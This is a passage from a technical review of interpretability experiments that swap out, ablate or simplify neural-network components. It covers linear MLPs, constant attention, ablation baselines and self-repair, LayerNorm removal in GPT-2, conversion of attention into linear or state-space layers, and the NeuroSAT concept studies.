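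The linear version also did much worse on fiction. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 36.7 percent higher than the original's right after the swap and 38.6 percent higher after fine-tuning. Balogh attributes the final gap to specializing on Wikipedia text, but most of it was there before fine-tuning. Maps fitted to Wikipedia text may be poor substitutes for the MLPs on fiction.

### Constant attention and simplified vision networks

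In earlier work, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) made a similar replacement in attention. For each attention head, they averaged the weights it gives to the positions over many texts, and used those averages for every input. The head's output still depends on the text, because the vectors it combines do, but the weights no longer do.

Hassid and colleagues tested three kinds of model (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), in two sizes each, on six language tasks. Fixing every attention head lowered scores by 8 percent on average, while fixing half of them had little effect. They kept the models frozen but trained a new classifier on top of each version. The classifier could adapt to the change, which makes the experiment slightly more forgiving than a pure direct swap.

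An average drop of 8 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well the models do with no attention. Hassid and colleagues also report scores with the weights set to zero. The scores here are for the smaller RoBERTa model.

| Task | Original | Average weights | Zero weights | Share of the gap closed by average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
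| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

The last column, computed from the other three, shows more mixed results. Fixed weights preserve almost all of attention's contribution to finding names, where the neighboring words probably provide most of the help. They preserve little of its contribution to comparing two sentences, where the score of 0.69 is fairly high mainly because the model reaches 0.66 with no attention.

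The damage was also larger on predicting masked words, the task these models were trained on. Their loss rose by between 1 and 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues think the models are so specialized in this task that they adapt poorly to any change, and point out that the loss of ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words, so its performance had less room to fall. Alternatively, predicting a word may need flexible attention more than the other tasks do.

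Among the six models, those with better original scores lost more when their attention became constant, so the average result may not apply to stronger models. More recent work uses fixed attention to study narrower questions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs. It makes selected heads attend equally to every position up to the current one, to test whether the recovery depends on those heads.

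*Nonlinear Advantage* (Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff, 2023) gradually removed nonlinearities from trained vision networks with ReLU activations. The method gave each channel (a group of units that share weights) an adjustable slope for negative inputs. At a slope of 0 the activation is an ordinary ReLU, and at 1 it is linear. A penalty pushed the slopes toward 1, and the method froze a channel as linear once its slope came within 1 percent of that value.

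ResNet56, a 56-layer network, fell from 92.7 to 89.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from 69.9 to 68.3 percent on the 100-class version. In another run, a network with 90.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 had so few nonlinear channels left that a typical path from input to output passed through only 2.7 of them.

Because the weights kept training during this process, the results show only that a network can end up with far fewer nonlinearities and still work. On the 100-class task, new networks trained from scratch with the same channels made linear did worse, scoring 66.8 percent. The gap was much larger without residual connections, where the networks trained from scratch scored 45.3 percent against 54.8 percent. Nonlinear steps may therefore help training find a good solution even when the finished network can work without many of them.

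Teney, Jiang and colleagues studied this effect on training directly in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). They learned new activation functions for transformers, then trained new models from scratch with those functions held fixed. The improvements were large on small algorithmic tasks and slight on language. Together with Balogh's results, this suggests that the standard nonlinearities are neither the best for training nor always necessary afterwards.

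### How a swap can exaggerate a component's importance

Li and Janson divide the damage from a direct swap into deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing gives the later layers misleading information, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of internal values that never occurred in training.

Suppose a component's output is always between 1 and 3, and a unit in the next layer switches on only when that output falls below 1. The unit normally stays off, but if a researcher replaces the output with 0, it switches on for every input and may disrupt everything after it. The researcher could then mistake the damage for evidence that the component was important. Replacing the output with its mean avoids the problem in this example, but the mean can also be a value the component never produces. If the outputs are spread around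 a circle, for instance, their mean is at the center, where no actual output falls.

Another option is resampling, which replaces the component's output with its output on a randomly chosen input. The network can produce this value, but it may conflict with the rest of the internal state. If one head's output indicates that the answer is "Mary" while all the others still indicate "John", the later layers receive contradictory signals that ordinary inputs would not create.

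Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its expected damage is the average of theirs. Zero, mean and resampling ablation remove the same information as optimal ablation, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

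They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For each attention head and MLP, they measured how much replacing it changed the model's predictions. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a matching sentence with different names.

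| Replacement value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89 percent of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was avoidable. The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important, and the ranking from zero ablation agreed least with the ranking from counterfactual values. Counterfactual values need carefully matched sentences, which are hard to construct for most tasks, so an optimal constant is useful in more situations.

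However, finding that constant takes a small amount of training. The constant depends on the task, and it can be a value that the component would never produce, as long as it keeps the loss low. So optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without the component's information when the replacement value is chosen to help it. The damage from a less carefully chosen value may be a better estimate of what happens in the existing network when a component fails.

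### How later layers can hide the damage

A swap can also do little damage because later components change their output in response. Researchers call this self-repair. They detect it by comparing a component's direct effect, which is how much it adds to a particular token's logit, with how far that logit falls when they remove the component. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so we can calculate the direct effect by multiplying that output by the token's readout weights. Without self-repair, removing the component should reduce the logit by at least the direct effect, and by more if later components also relied on it.

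McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that for most prompts and layers, replacing a layer's output changed the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer's direct effect. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, the beginnings of factual statements, such as one about the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They then replaced each layer's output in turn with its values from 15 other prompts.

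To find out why, they measured the direct effects of all the later layers again after each replacement. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer's contribution to that answer was gone. On average, these changes only partly compensated for the replacement. The compensation also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

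Replacing a whole attention layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore replaced single attention heads and used text from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

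If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced by something with no effect, and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In a test on a million tokens, self-repair occurred for many heads in Pythia-1B, and it also occurred in other models. It was seldom complete, and it varied too much between tokens for a simple rule such as "late heads are 70 percent repaired" to describe it. For some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, so replacing the head raised the logit of the correct token.

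Part of the effect doesn't involve any component taking over. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Replacing a head often shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to S′ and all the remaining contributions become larger. If nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

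If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent increase in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

The size of this effect again depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda looked at one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell for 90.7 percent of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled value, 98.8 percent with the mean, and all of them with zero. So zero ablation can exaggerate damage by producing unfamiliar states, but it can also hide damage by shrinking the divisor. It's hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

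*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether "repair" is the right description, arguing that the apparent compensation arises because some components already oppose others in the intact model. Suppose head A adds 2 to a token's logit, and head B always subtracts half of whatever A adds. Their combined contribution is 1. If we remove A, B has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. We would measure self-repair of 1, even though B has followed the same rule throughout and hasn't taken over A's function.

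The late MLPs in Chinchilla fit this description, since they pushed less against the top answer when it had less support. The growth of attention layer 20 fits it less obviously. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence that both kinds of change can happen in the same model. It describes removing, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more of these heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, while the heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, until almost none of their suppression was left.

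Another test in that work removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup response must therefore depend on more than the loss of that direct signal, perhaps on changes that reach the backup heads through other components.

A swap can be harmless for either reason, and the score alone doesn't show which. If other components had been counteracting the original and do so less after the swap, the original had little net influence on the answer, despite its large direct effect. If a backup component takes over the original's job, the original may have been doing important work that the swap failed to reveal.

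Researchers can check whether later components compensate for a replacement by holding those components' outputs at the values they had in the intact network, as Rushing and Nanda did to isolate the effect of normalization. If the damage is much larger with the outputs fixed, the later components were compensating. The same check would be useful for linear replacements, because a linear map that raises perplexity by only 1.6 percent might closely match the MLP, or later layers might be correcting its errors.

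## Replacing a component and fine-tuning the rest

Some components, such as LayerNorm in GPT-2, can't be swapped directly because the network stops working without them. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) made every normalization step in GPT-2 Small linear at once. The cross-entropy loss either stayed far above 20 or became NaN, whereas guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Further training didn't repair the model. But when Heimersheim changed the steps gradually and let the other weights adapt in between, the model ended up performing about as well as before.

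### Making LayerNorm linear

For a vector x, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the average of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The replacement is the same formula with a fixed number σ̄ instead of σ:

replacement(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

Heimersheim set σ̄ to the average standard deviation over a few samples of text. Every remaining operation is affine, so the next layer's weights can absorb the whole step.

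If x doubles, σ doubles too, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. With a fixed divisor, the output doubles (apart from the shift β). LayerNorm therefore corrects errors of scale before each layer, while a fixed divisor leaves them in place. This probably explains why replacing every LayerNorm step at once is so destructive. When a layer receives an input of the wrong size, its output is also the wrong size, and no later step corrects it.

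The fixed divisor is nearly right for most tokens, because σ varies little between them. The exceptions are the first token of a text and the end-of-text marker. In GPT-2 models, the first token's vector is typically almost ten times as long as the others, so the ordinary divisor would leave it almost ten times too large. Heimersheim used a second, larger fixed divisor for these tokens and removed this special treatment near the end of the process.

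The order of replacement also mattered. In each of GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks, Heimersheim split the normalization before attention into two copies, one for the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and one for the values, which determine what it copies from there. The copy for the values was more sensitive, so Heimersheim replaced it later. The best run began with 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Heimersheim then replaced the normalizations before the MLPs one at a time, from the first block to the last, with 20 training steps between replacements, and did the same for the queries and keys, then the values, and then the final normalization. The whole run took 1,200 training steps, or about 590 million tokens.

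Another run replaced all the steps inside the blocks at once but kept the final normalization and the special constants a little longer. It also recovered, but only to a loss of 3.130, compared with 3.000 for the best run. It was also shorter and used a different learning-rate schedule, so replacing the steps all at once may not explain the whole difference.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The average standard deviation drifts during fine-tuning, so they kept recomputing it and fixed each divisor only at the moment of replacement. They also added an auxiliary loss to the training objective:

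auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the vector that reaches the final normalization, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average covers all positions. The target σ̂ is the average standard deviation of ordinary tokens only. The penalty also applies to first tokens, but they don't affect the target, so training pushes their standard deviations toward σ̂.

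An earlier version without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models. Even with the penalty, some runs failed, most often because gradients exploded while the normalization for the values was being removed. The larger models also needed a lot of compute-intensive tuning, so it's uncertain how easily the method would transfer to other model families.

### What the removal costs

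The losses below, including those of the matched controls, were measured on held-out text from OpenWebText (the fine-tuning dataset) and on a filtered version of The Pile.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
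| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, all four models without LayerNorm have lower loss than the originals, by 0.021 for Small and 0.052 for XL. The controls improved more, so the gain can't be attributed to removing LayerNorm. Compared with the controls, the models without LayerNorm have a loss 0.067 higher for Small and 0.025 higher for XL, which raises perplexity by about 7 and 2.6 percent.

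On the filtered Pile, by contrast, comparing with the originals overstates the harm of removing LayerNorm, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText made even the controls worse at this text. The Large model without LayerNorm is 0.081 worse than the original but only 0.009 worse than its control, so most of the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

More training didn't close the remaining gap, which may come partly from the auxiliary loss, since the controls didn't have it. Heimersheim estimated that a difference of 0.05 is roughly what you would see if GPT-2 Small had 93 million weights instead of 117 million. That would matter to a company training a competitive model, but much less to a researcher who wants a simpler one to study.

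On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original model. But its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and 99.9 percent of its losses were between zero and 48.6. The mean was high because of the remaining 0.1 percent of tokens, whose average loss must have been more than 80,000.

Such losses are possible because the logits no longer have a limit. LayerNorm keeps them within a fixed range by giving the final vector about the same length every time, before the learned scale and shift. With a constant divisor, an extremely long vector produces extreme logits, which can make the probability of the correct token practically zero. The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. On this dataset, the XL model was only 0.017 worse than its control, so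 the catastrophic cases seem to involve text that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

### What changed inside GPT-2

The vectors for first tokens changed the most. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, their length grows from about 500 to 3,600, mainly because of one attention head in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, their length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to that of other tokens' vectors. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in experiments without the auxiliary loss, so that loss can't be the only cause.

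Many attention heads in language models give much of their attention to the first token regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. After the removal, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 percent to 45.3 percent. (Baroni and colleagues don't state the model size for this comparison.) The drop is modest given how much shorter the first token's vector became, so the vector's length can't be the whole reason heads attend to that token.

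The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the output probabilities fell from 2.86 to 2.53, which is like choosing among 13 equally likely tokens instead of 17. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The published figure for the original model is 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019, which would mean the error almost doubled.

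Part of the explanation may be a set of units in the last MLP called confidence neurons. They have large outgoing weights but change every token's logit by about the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this has almost no direct effect on the probabilities. However, the neurons' output also lengthens the final vector, which increases LayerNorm's divisor and shrinks the differences between logits. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits of 4 and 2. The first has a probability of 88 percent. If a confidence neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probability falls to 73 percent.

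With a fixed divisor, this can't happen. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, its control and the version without LayerNorm. Replacing any of them with its mean raised the original's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. These neurons were also weaker in the control than in the original, so fine-tuning alone accounts for some of the change.

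These results limit the conclusion that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". GPT-2 can learn to predict text almost as well without LayerNorm, but the original GPT-2 uses it to regulate its confidence and fails completely when the divisors are frozen without fine-tuning. As with the DeiT-Tiny networks that recovered even from random pruning, the score after training doesn't show what the component had been doing. Heimersheim hopes, but doesn't assume, that findings about the simplified model will carry over to the original. Findings related to confidence or first tokens probably won't.

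The simplified model is easier to analyze in at least one respect. Direct logit attribution, the usual way of calculating a component's direct effect from the readout weights, holds the final divisor fixed, but the true direct effect includes the change in the divisor when the component's output is removed. In GPT-2 Small, the estimate's average error was 49 percent of the true effect's average size, and in the control it was 58 percent. Without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero because the divisor never changes. Removing LayerNorm also removes the part of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to normalization.

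Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small didn't make attribution patching more accurate. The errors were about the same with and without it on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind. Attribution patching estimates the effect of an interchange intervention by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the output. LayerNorm seemed a likely source of error because its output doesn't change with the length of its input vector, so the slope in that direction is zero. The errors probably come from other nonlinearities, in attention or the MLPs.

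### Converting attention into a recurrent layer

A more drastic change replaces attention with a layer that uses a fixed amount of memory. An attention head compares the current position's query q with the key kᵢ of each earlier position, and weights that position's value vᵢ in proportion to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key. The model must store every key and value, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

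Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(kᵢ), where φ is a function that transforms each vector separately. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, give the output as

output = φ(q)ᵀS / φ(q)ᵀz, with S = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and z = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ)

The sums S and z don't depend on the query. Each new token adds one term to both, and neither takes up more space as the text gets longer. The layer has become a recurrent network with S and z as its hidden state. State-space models, another family of recurrent layers, use the similar update

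hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dₜxₜ

where yₜ is the output and A, B, C and D usually depend on the input. Unlike the plain recurrent cell, this update has no activation function around the old state.

The model can lose the ability to pick out a single token. Suppose a query has a score of 6 with one key and 0 with 99 others. The exponential gives the matching key a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 99), or 80 percent. If φ puts a 1 in front of each vector, the weight is proportional to 1 + q·k instead, and the matching key gets 7/106, or less than 7 percent. Better choices of φ come closer to the exponential, but the state S still has a fixed size. If φ produces 64 numbers, S can keep at most 64 keys fully separate. With more keys than that, the stored values interfere with each other.

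To convert an existing model, researchers generally use the original as a teacher. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes MOHAWK, a method with three stages. The first stage trains each new layer to combine positions with weights similar to those of the attention layer it replaces. The second trains the layer's output to match the original's. Both stages use inputs from the original network, so each layer learns separately from the other new layers. In the last stage, the researchers copy over the remaining weights, such as the MLPs and embeddings, and train the whole network to reproduce the original's output probabilities. This lets the network correct errors that compound from layer to layer, as they did with Balogh's linear MLPs.

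### The heads behind retrieval

Converted models often do well on general knowledge but badly on retrieval, the ability to find something stated earlier in the text. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced much of this difference to a small number of attention heads. The study began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model has to answer with a letter, so it must know the answer and also find the letter next to it.

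In a multiple-choice question, an attention head called a gather head collects the content of each answer option at the option's last token, usually the line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and takes information mainly from the one that fits the question. The same process can look up a value in a list of pairs such as "scallops: 84".

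To isolate these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of Llama-3.1-8B until its MMLU score was about to collapse. They then kept only one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model scored 66 percent on MMLU but only 39 percent on a set of knowledge tasks. Removing either head lowered the MMLU score to about 25 percent, the level of random guessing, and left the knowledge score unchanged.

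The reduced model exaggerates how much depends on a single head, because most of the components that could take over for it are gone. In the complete model, which has about a thousand heads, removing just one could still have a large effect. When the prompt listed 20 pairs, removing the gather head lowered accuracy at looking up a value from 85.6 to 76 percent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 percent.

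The same heads account for much of the performance lost in conversion. Bick and colleagues converted every attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B into a state-space layer, training each layer separately and skipping the final training of the whole network. The converted model scored 64 percent on the knowledge tasks, close to the original's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, compared with 67. They then put the original layers back one at a time, with no fine-tuning. Most made little difference or lowered the score, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50 percent. Restoring just the aggregate head they had already identified raised it to 44 percent, and adding one more head from the same layer brought it to 50, so two heads accounted for about half of the loss on MMLU.

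Conversion works much better with the final training included. Llamba-8B, a state-space model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, scores 60.7 percent on MMLU. To see how it retrieves information, Bick and colleagues ranked the heads in both models by disabling each one on a value-lookup task, then disabled the most important retrieval heads.

| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge | Llamba-8B: MMLU | Llamba-8B: knowledge |
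|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 68.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 61.9% | 67.1% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 38.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| 30 | 38.7% | 64.4% | 58.1% | 68.2% |

Removing 20 heads eliminates most of Llama's advantage over guessing but hardly affects Llamba's performance. Bick and colleagues conclude that Llamba, the converted model, spreads retrieval over many weaker heads. Its heads still gather and aggregate in the same two layers as the original's, but their attention is more diffuse.

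Llamba therefore kept Llama's two-stage strategy but not its division of work among the heads, so whether the mechanism survived depends on how precisely we describe it. Disabling certain heads prevents retrieval in Llama, but the equivalent intervention barely works on Llamba.

The flat results for Llamba call for some caution, though. The ranking came from disabling heads one at a time, so it may have missed important heads whose role other heads can take over. The smaller Llamba-3B also lost ten points on MMLU when the first ten heads were disabled, then only about one more over the next twenty.

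### Keeping the heads that matter

If a few heads do most of the retrieval, a conversion could keep those heads and replace the rest. Bick and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. They set each head's output to zero in turn and ranked the heads by how much this hurt the model's ability to look up values. They then kept the highest-ranked heads and replaced the others with state-space components. The middle two columns of the table show the converted model's average score as a percentage of the original's.

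| Attention heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Accuracy at looking up values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| 512 | 103.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The network needs attention for the retrieval tasks, but apparently not for the knowledge tasks. Ten heads recover most of the lost retrieval performance. The model in the last row kept all its attention and still went through distillation, so it serves as a control. Replacing 502 heads lowered the retrieval score by about three points relative to that control.

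The choice of heads matters more than their number. Keeping all 128 attention heads in four of the 16 layers preserved 89 to 98 percent of retrieval performance, depending on which layers were chosen. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) takes a similar approach with whole layers and leaves those most important for recall unconverted.

Bick and colleagues also tested which parts of the converted model did the retrieval. In the version with 20 attention heads, they disabled every head in turn. Accuracy at looking up values fell below 70 percent when they disabled any one of 11 attention heads, but only 5 of the 492 state-space heads had the same effect. So most of the retrieval stayed in the original attention heads, though the new components had taken on some of it. This is much better evidence that a mechanism survived than the benchmark scores, because it shows where the model does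 the retrieval. But the test covers only simple lookups, and retrieval that takes several steps may depend on other heads.

### When the network bypasses its replacement

A converted model can also do well without using the new component. Some methods combine linear attention with sliding-window attention, which is ordinary attention limited to the most recent tokens. Benfeghoul and colleagues used LoLCATs to convert two models this way. The window covered 64 tokens, the linear branch handled all earlier tokens, and the layer averaged the two outputs. They also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B published by the developers of LoLCATs. They then switched off each branch in turn and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks.

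| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 68.3% | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Window and linear | 65.5% | 67.6% | 71.1% |
| Window only | 65.6% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Linear only | 34.8% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| None | 34.4% | 34.2% | 33.9% |

With both branches active, the conversions look successful because the models keep their performance by still using ordinary attention over short distances. Switching off the linear branch makes almost no difference in two of the models and lowers the third's score by 1.5 points. With the linear branch alone, the models do no better than with no attention. Both results are close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, since some of the questions have two options and others four.

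The benchmarks make this harder to notice, because many of their questions are short. Information can also travel beyond 64 tokens by moving one window further in each layer. The linear branch may therefore have had little to add on these tests, and it might matter more on longer texts. Its failure when used alone is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it had learned to handle only the tokens outside the window.

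A further experiment explains the failure more clearly. Benfeghoul and colleagues trained the linear branch of Mistral-7B with different objectives and tested it alone, before fine-tuning the other weights. The model averaged 47.2 percent when the branch had been trained to reproduce the full attention output by itself, but 35.4 percent when it had been trained to do so jointly with the window. In joint training, the window already supplies most of the required output, so the linear branch gets little training signal.

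This suggests three remedies. Researchers can train the linear branch alone and add the window only when they use the model. They can also add the window for a short period of fine-tuning at the end, although with longer fine-tuning the network tends to rely on it again. Or they can switch off the window at random during training, for example 90 percent of the time at first and 50 percent later. In a network trained this way, the window alone did much worse than both branches together, which indicates that the network was using linear attention. Benfeghoul and colleagues report that all three methods recover more than 95 percent of the original performance.

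### Long texts and later fine-tuning

Linear attention is meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts, so short benchmarks test it where it is least useful. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that converted models with good scores on short tasks could fall into repetition or unrelated text when they wrote at length. They attribute this to the usual training, in which the converted model predicts the next token of existing texts. When the model writes by itself, each mistake becomes part of the text and changes the recurrent state, and the model has never learned to recover from its own mistakes.

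The method adds a stage in which the converted model generates continuations and the original model computes its own probabilities at each token. Training then reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities. The continuations start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000.

Raje and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, keeping nine attention layers and converting the other 27. Both converted models matched the originals at finding a fact hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of text. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they scored 92 and 93.8 percent, compared with 96.4 and 97 percent for the originals. Across the mathematics tests, the converted models retained 83 and 93 percent of the originals' average score, while the best earlier method the researchers tested retained 66 percent of its teacher model's average.

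This is the best evidence so far that a network can lose three quarters of its attention layers and still handle long texts. It is weaker evidence about how the network does so, because the nine remaining attention layers could also change during training and may have taken over retrieval from the converted layers. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to disable individual heads and layers, as Bick and colleagues did.

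Relying on a few attention layers also makes a converted model vulnerable to damage from later training. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several converted models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models got better at reasoning but much worse at recall over long texts. On one test of finding a fact hidden in 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B's accuracy fell from 67.2 to 9.4 percent.

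Zhou and colleagues argue that each step in a worked solution depends mainly on the steps just before it, so training strengthens attention to nearby tokens and weakens attention to distant ones. To support this, they prove that the training signal for attention shrinks exponentially with distance. The proof makes the strong simplification that the solution moves between a limited number of hidden states, each depending only on the previous one. One of their measurements also fits the argument poorly, because tokens recurred over longer distances in the worked solutions (a decay length of about 172 tokens) than in ordinary prose (about 115).

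Their repair is more convincing than the proof. In the remaining attention layers, they reset the weights that produce queries and keys to their values from before fine-tuning, and changed no others. This raised the accuracy of the smaller HypeNet-5B on a harder version of the test from 65.4 to 76.4 percent, and its reasoning stayed strong. Much of the information needed for recall must therefore still have been available to the network, which had partly lost the ability to attend to the right place.

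## Retraining a simpler network: the NeuroSAT experiments

A retrained network, unlike the fine-tuned ones, inherits no weights from the original. Shoham and colleagues built two simplified versions of NeuroSAT and looked for the original's concepts in both. They could train one from scratch, but could train the other only by having it copy NeuroSAT's internal states. They write that neither simplification changed the accuracy, but the figures in their appendix contradict this.

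### How NeuroSAT works

A satisfiability problem is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y or z". Each item is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation, and a clause holds if at least one of its literals is true. A solver must find an assignment (a value of true or false for every variable) that makes all the clauses hold, or determine that none exists. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals.

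The clause density c is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. In random 3-SAT, where the literals in each clause are random, large formulas almost always have a solution when c is below about 4.26 and almost never when it is above. They get harder to solve as c approaches this threshold. Planted formulas have a solution at any density, because they are generated by first picking an assignment and then including only clauses it satisfies.

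NeuroSAT is a graph neural network (GNN), which means that it computes on a graph. The graph has a node for every literal and every clause, and lines join each literal to the clauses that contain it. Each node has a vector of 128 numbers. In every round, the clauses update their vectors, and then the literals do:

C ← LSTM₁(C, Mᵀ L_msg(L))

L ← LSTM₂(L, flip(L), M C_msg(C))

Each row of C is the vector of a clause, and each row of L is the vector of a literal. M is a table with a 1 wherever a literal occurs in a clause, so multiplying by M or its transpose adds up the messages that reach each node. L_msg and C_msg are three-layer MLPs that turn vectors into messages. The flip operation swaps each literal's vector with that of its negation, so the update for "x" can take "not x" into account. After the last round, another MLP turns each literal's vector into a vote, and the average vote is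 the prediction.

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018) describes NeuroSAT, a network trained with one bit per formula, indicating whether a solution exists. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) explains how the training data prevent shortcuts. The generator adds random clauses until the formula has no solution, then negates one literal in the last clause to produce an almost identical formula that has one. NeuroSAT classifies about 85 percent of formulas with 40 variables correctly. It never sees a solution during training, but when it predicts that a formula has one, researchers can nearly always read the solution from the literals' vectors. Because NeuroSAT uses the same weights in every round, it can run for more rounds than in training, which helps on larger formulas.

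### Concepts in two directions

The most important concept that Shoham and colleagues found is support. A variable supports a clause if it is the only one that makes the clause true. Suppose the clause is "x or not y or z", where x and y are true and z is false. Only the first literal is true, so x supports the clause, and changing x to false would make the clause false. If z were also true, the clause would stay true after changing either x or z alone, so no variable would support it.

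A variable's support is the number of clauses that it alone satisfies. Flipping the variable breaks exactly those clauses, so flipping one with a support of zero breaks none. Support is therefore a good guide to which variables a solver can safely change.

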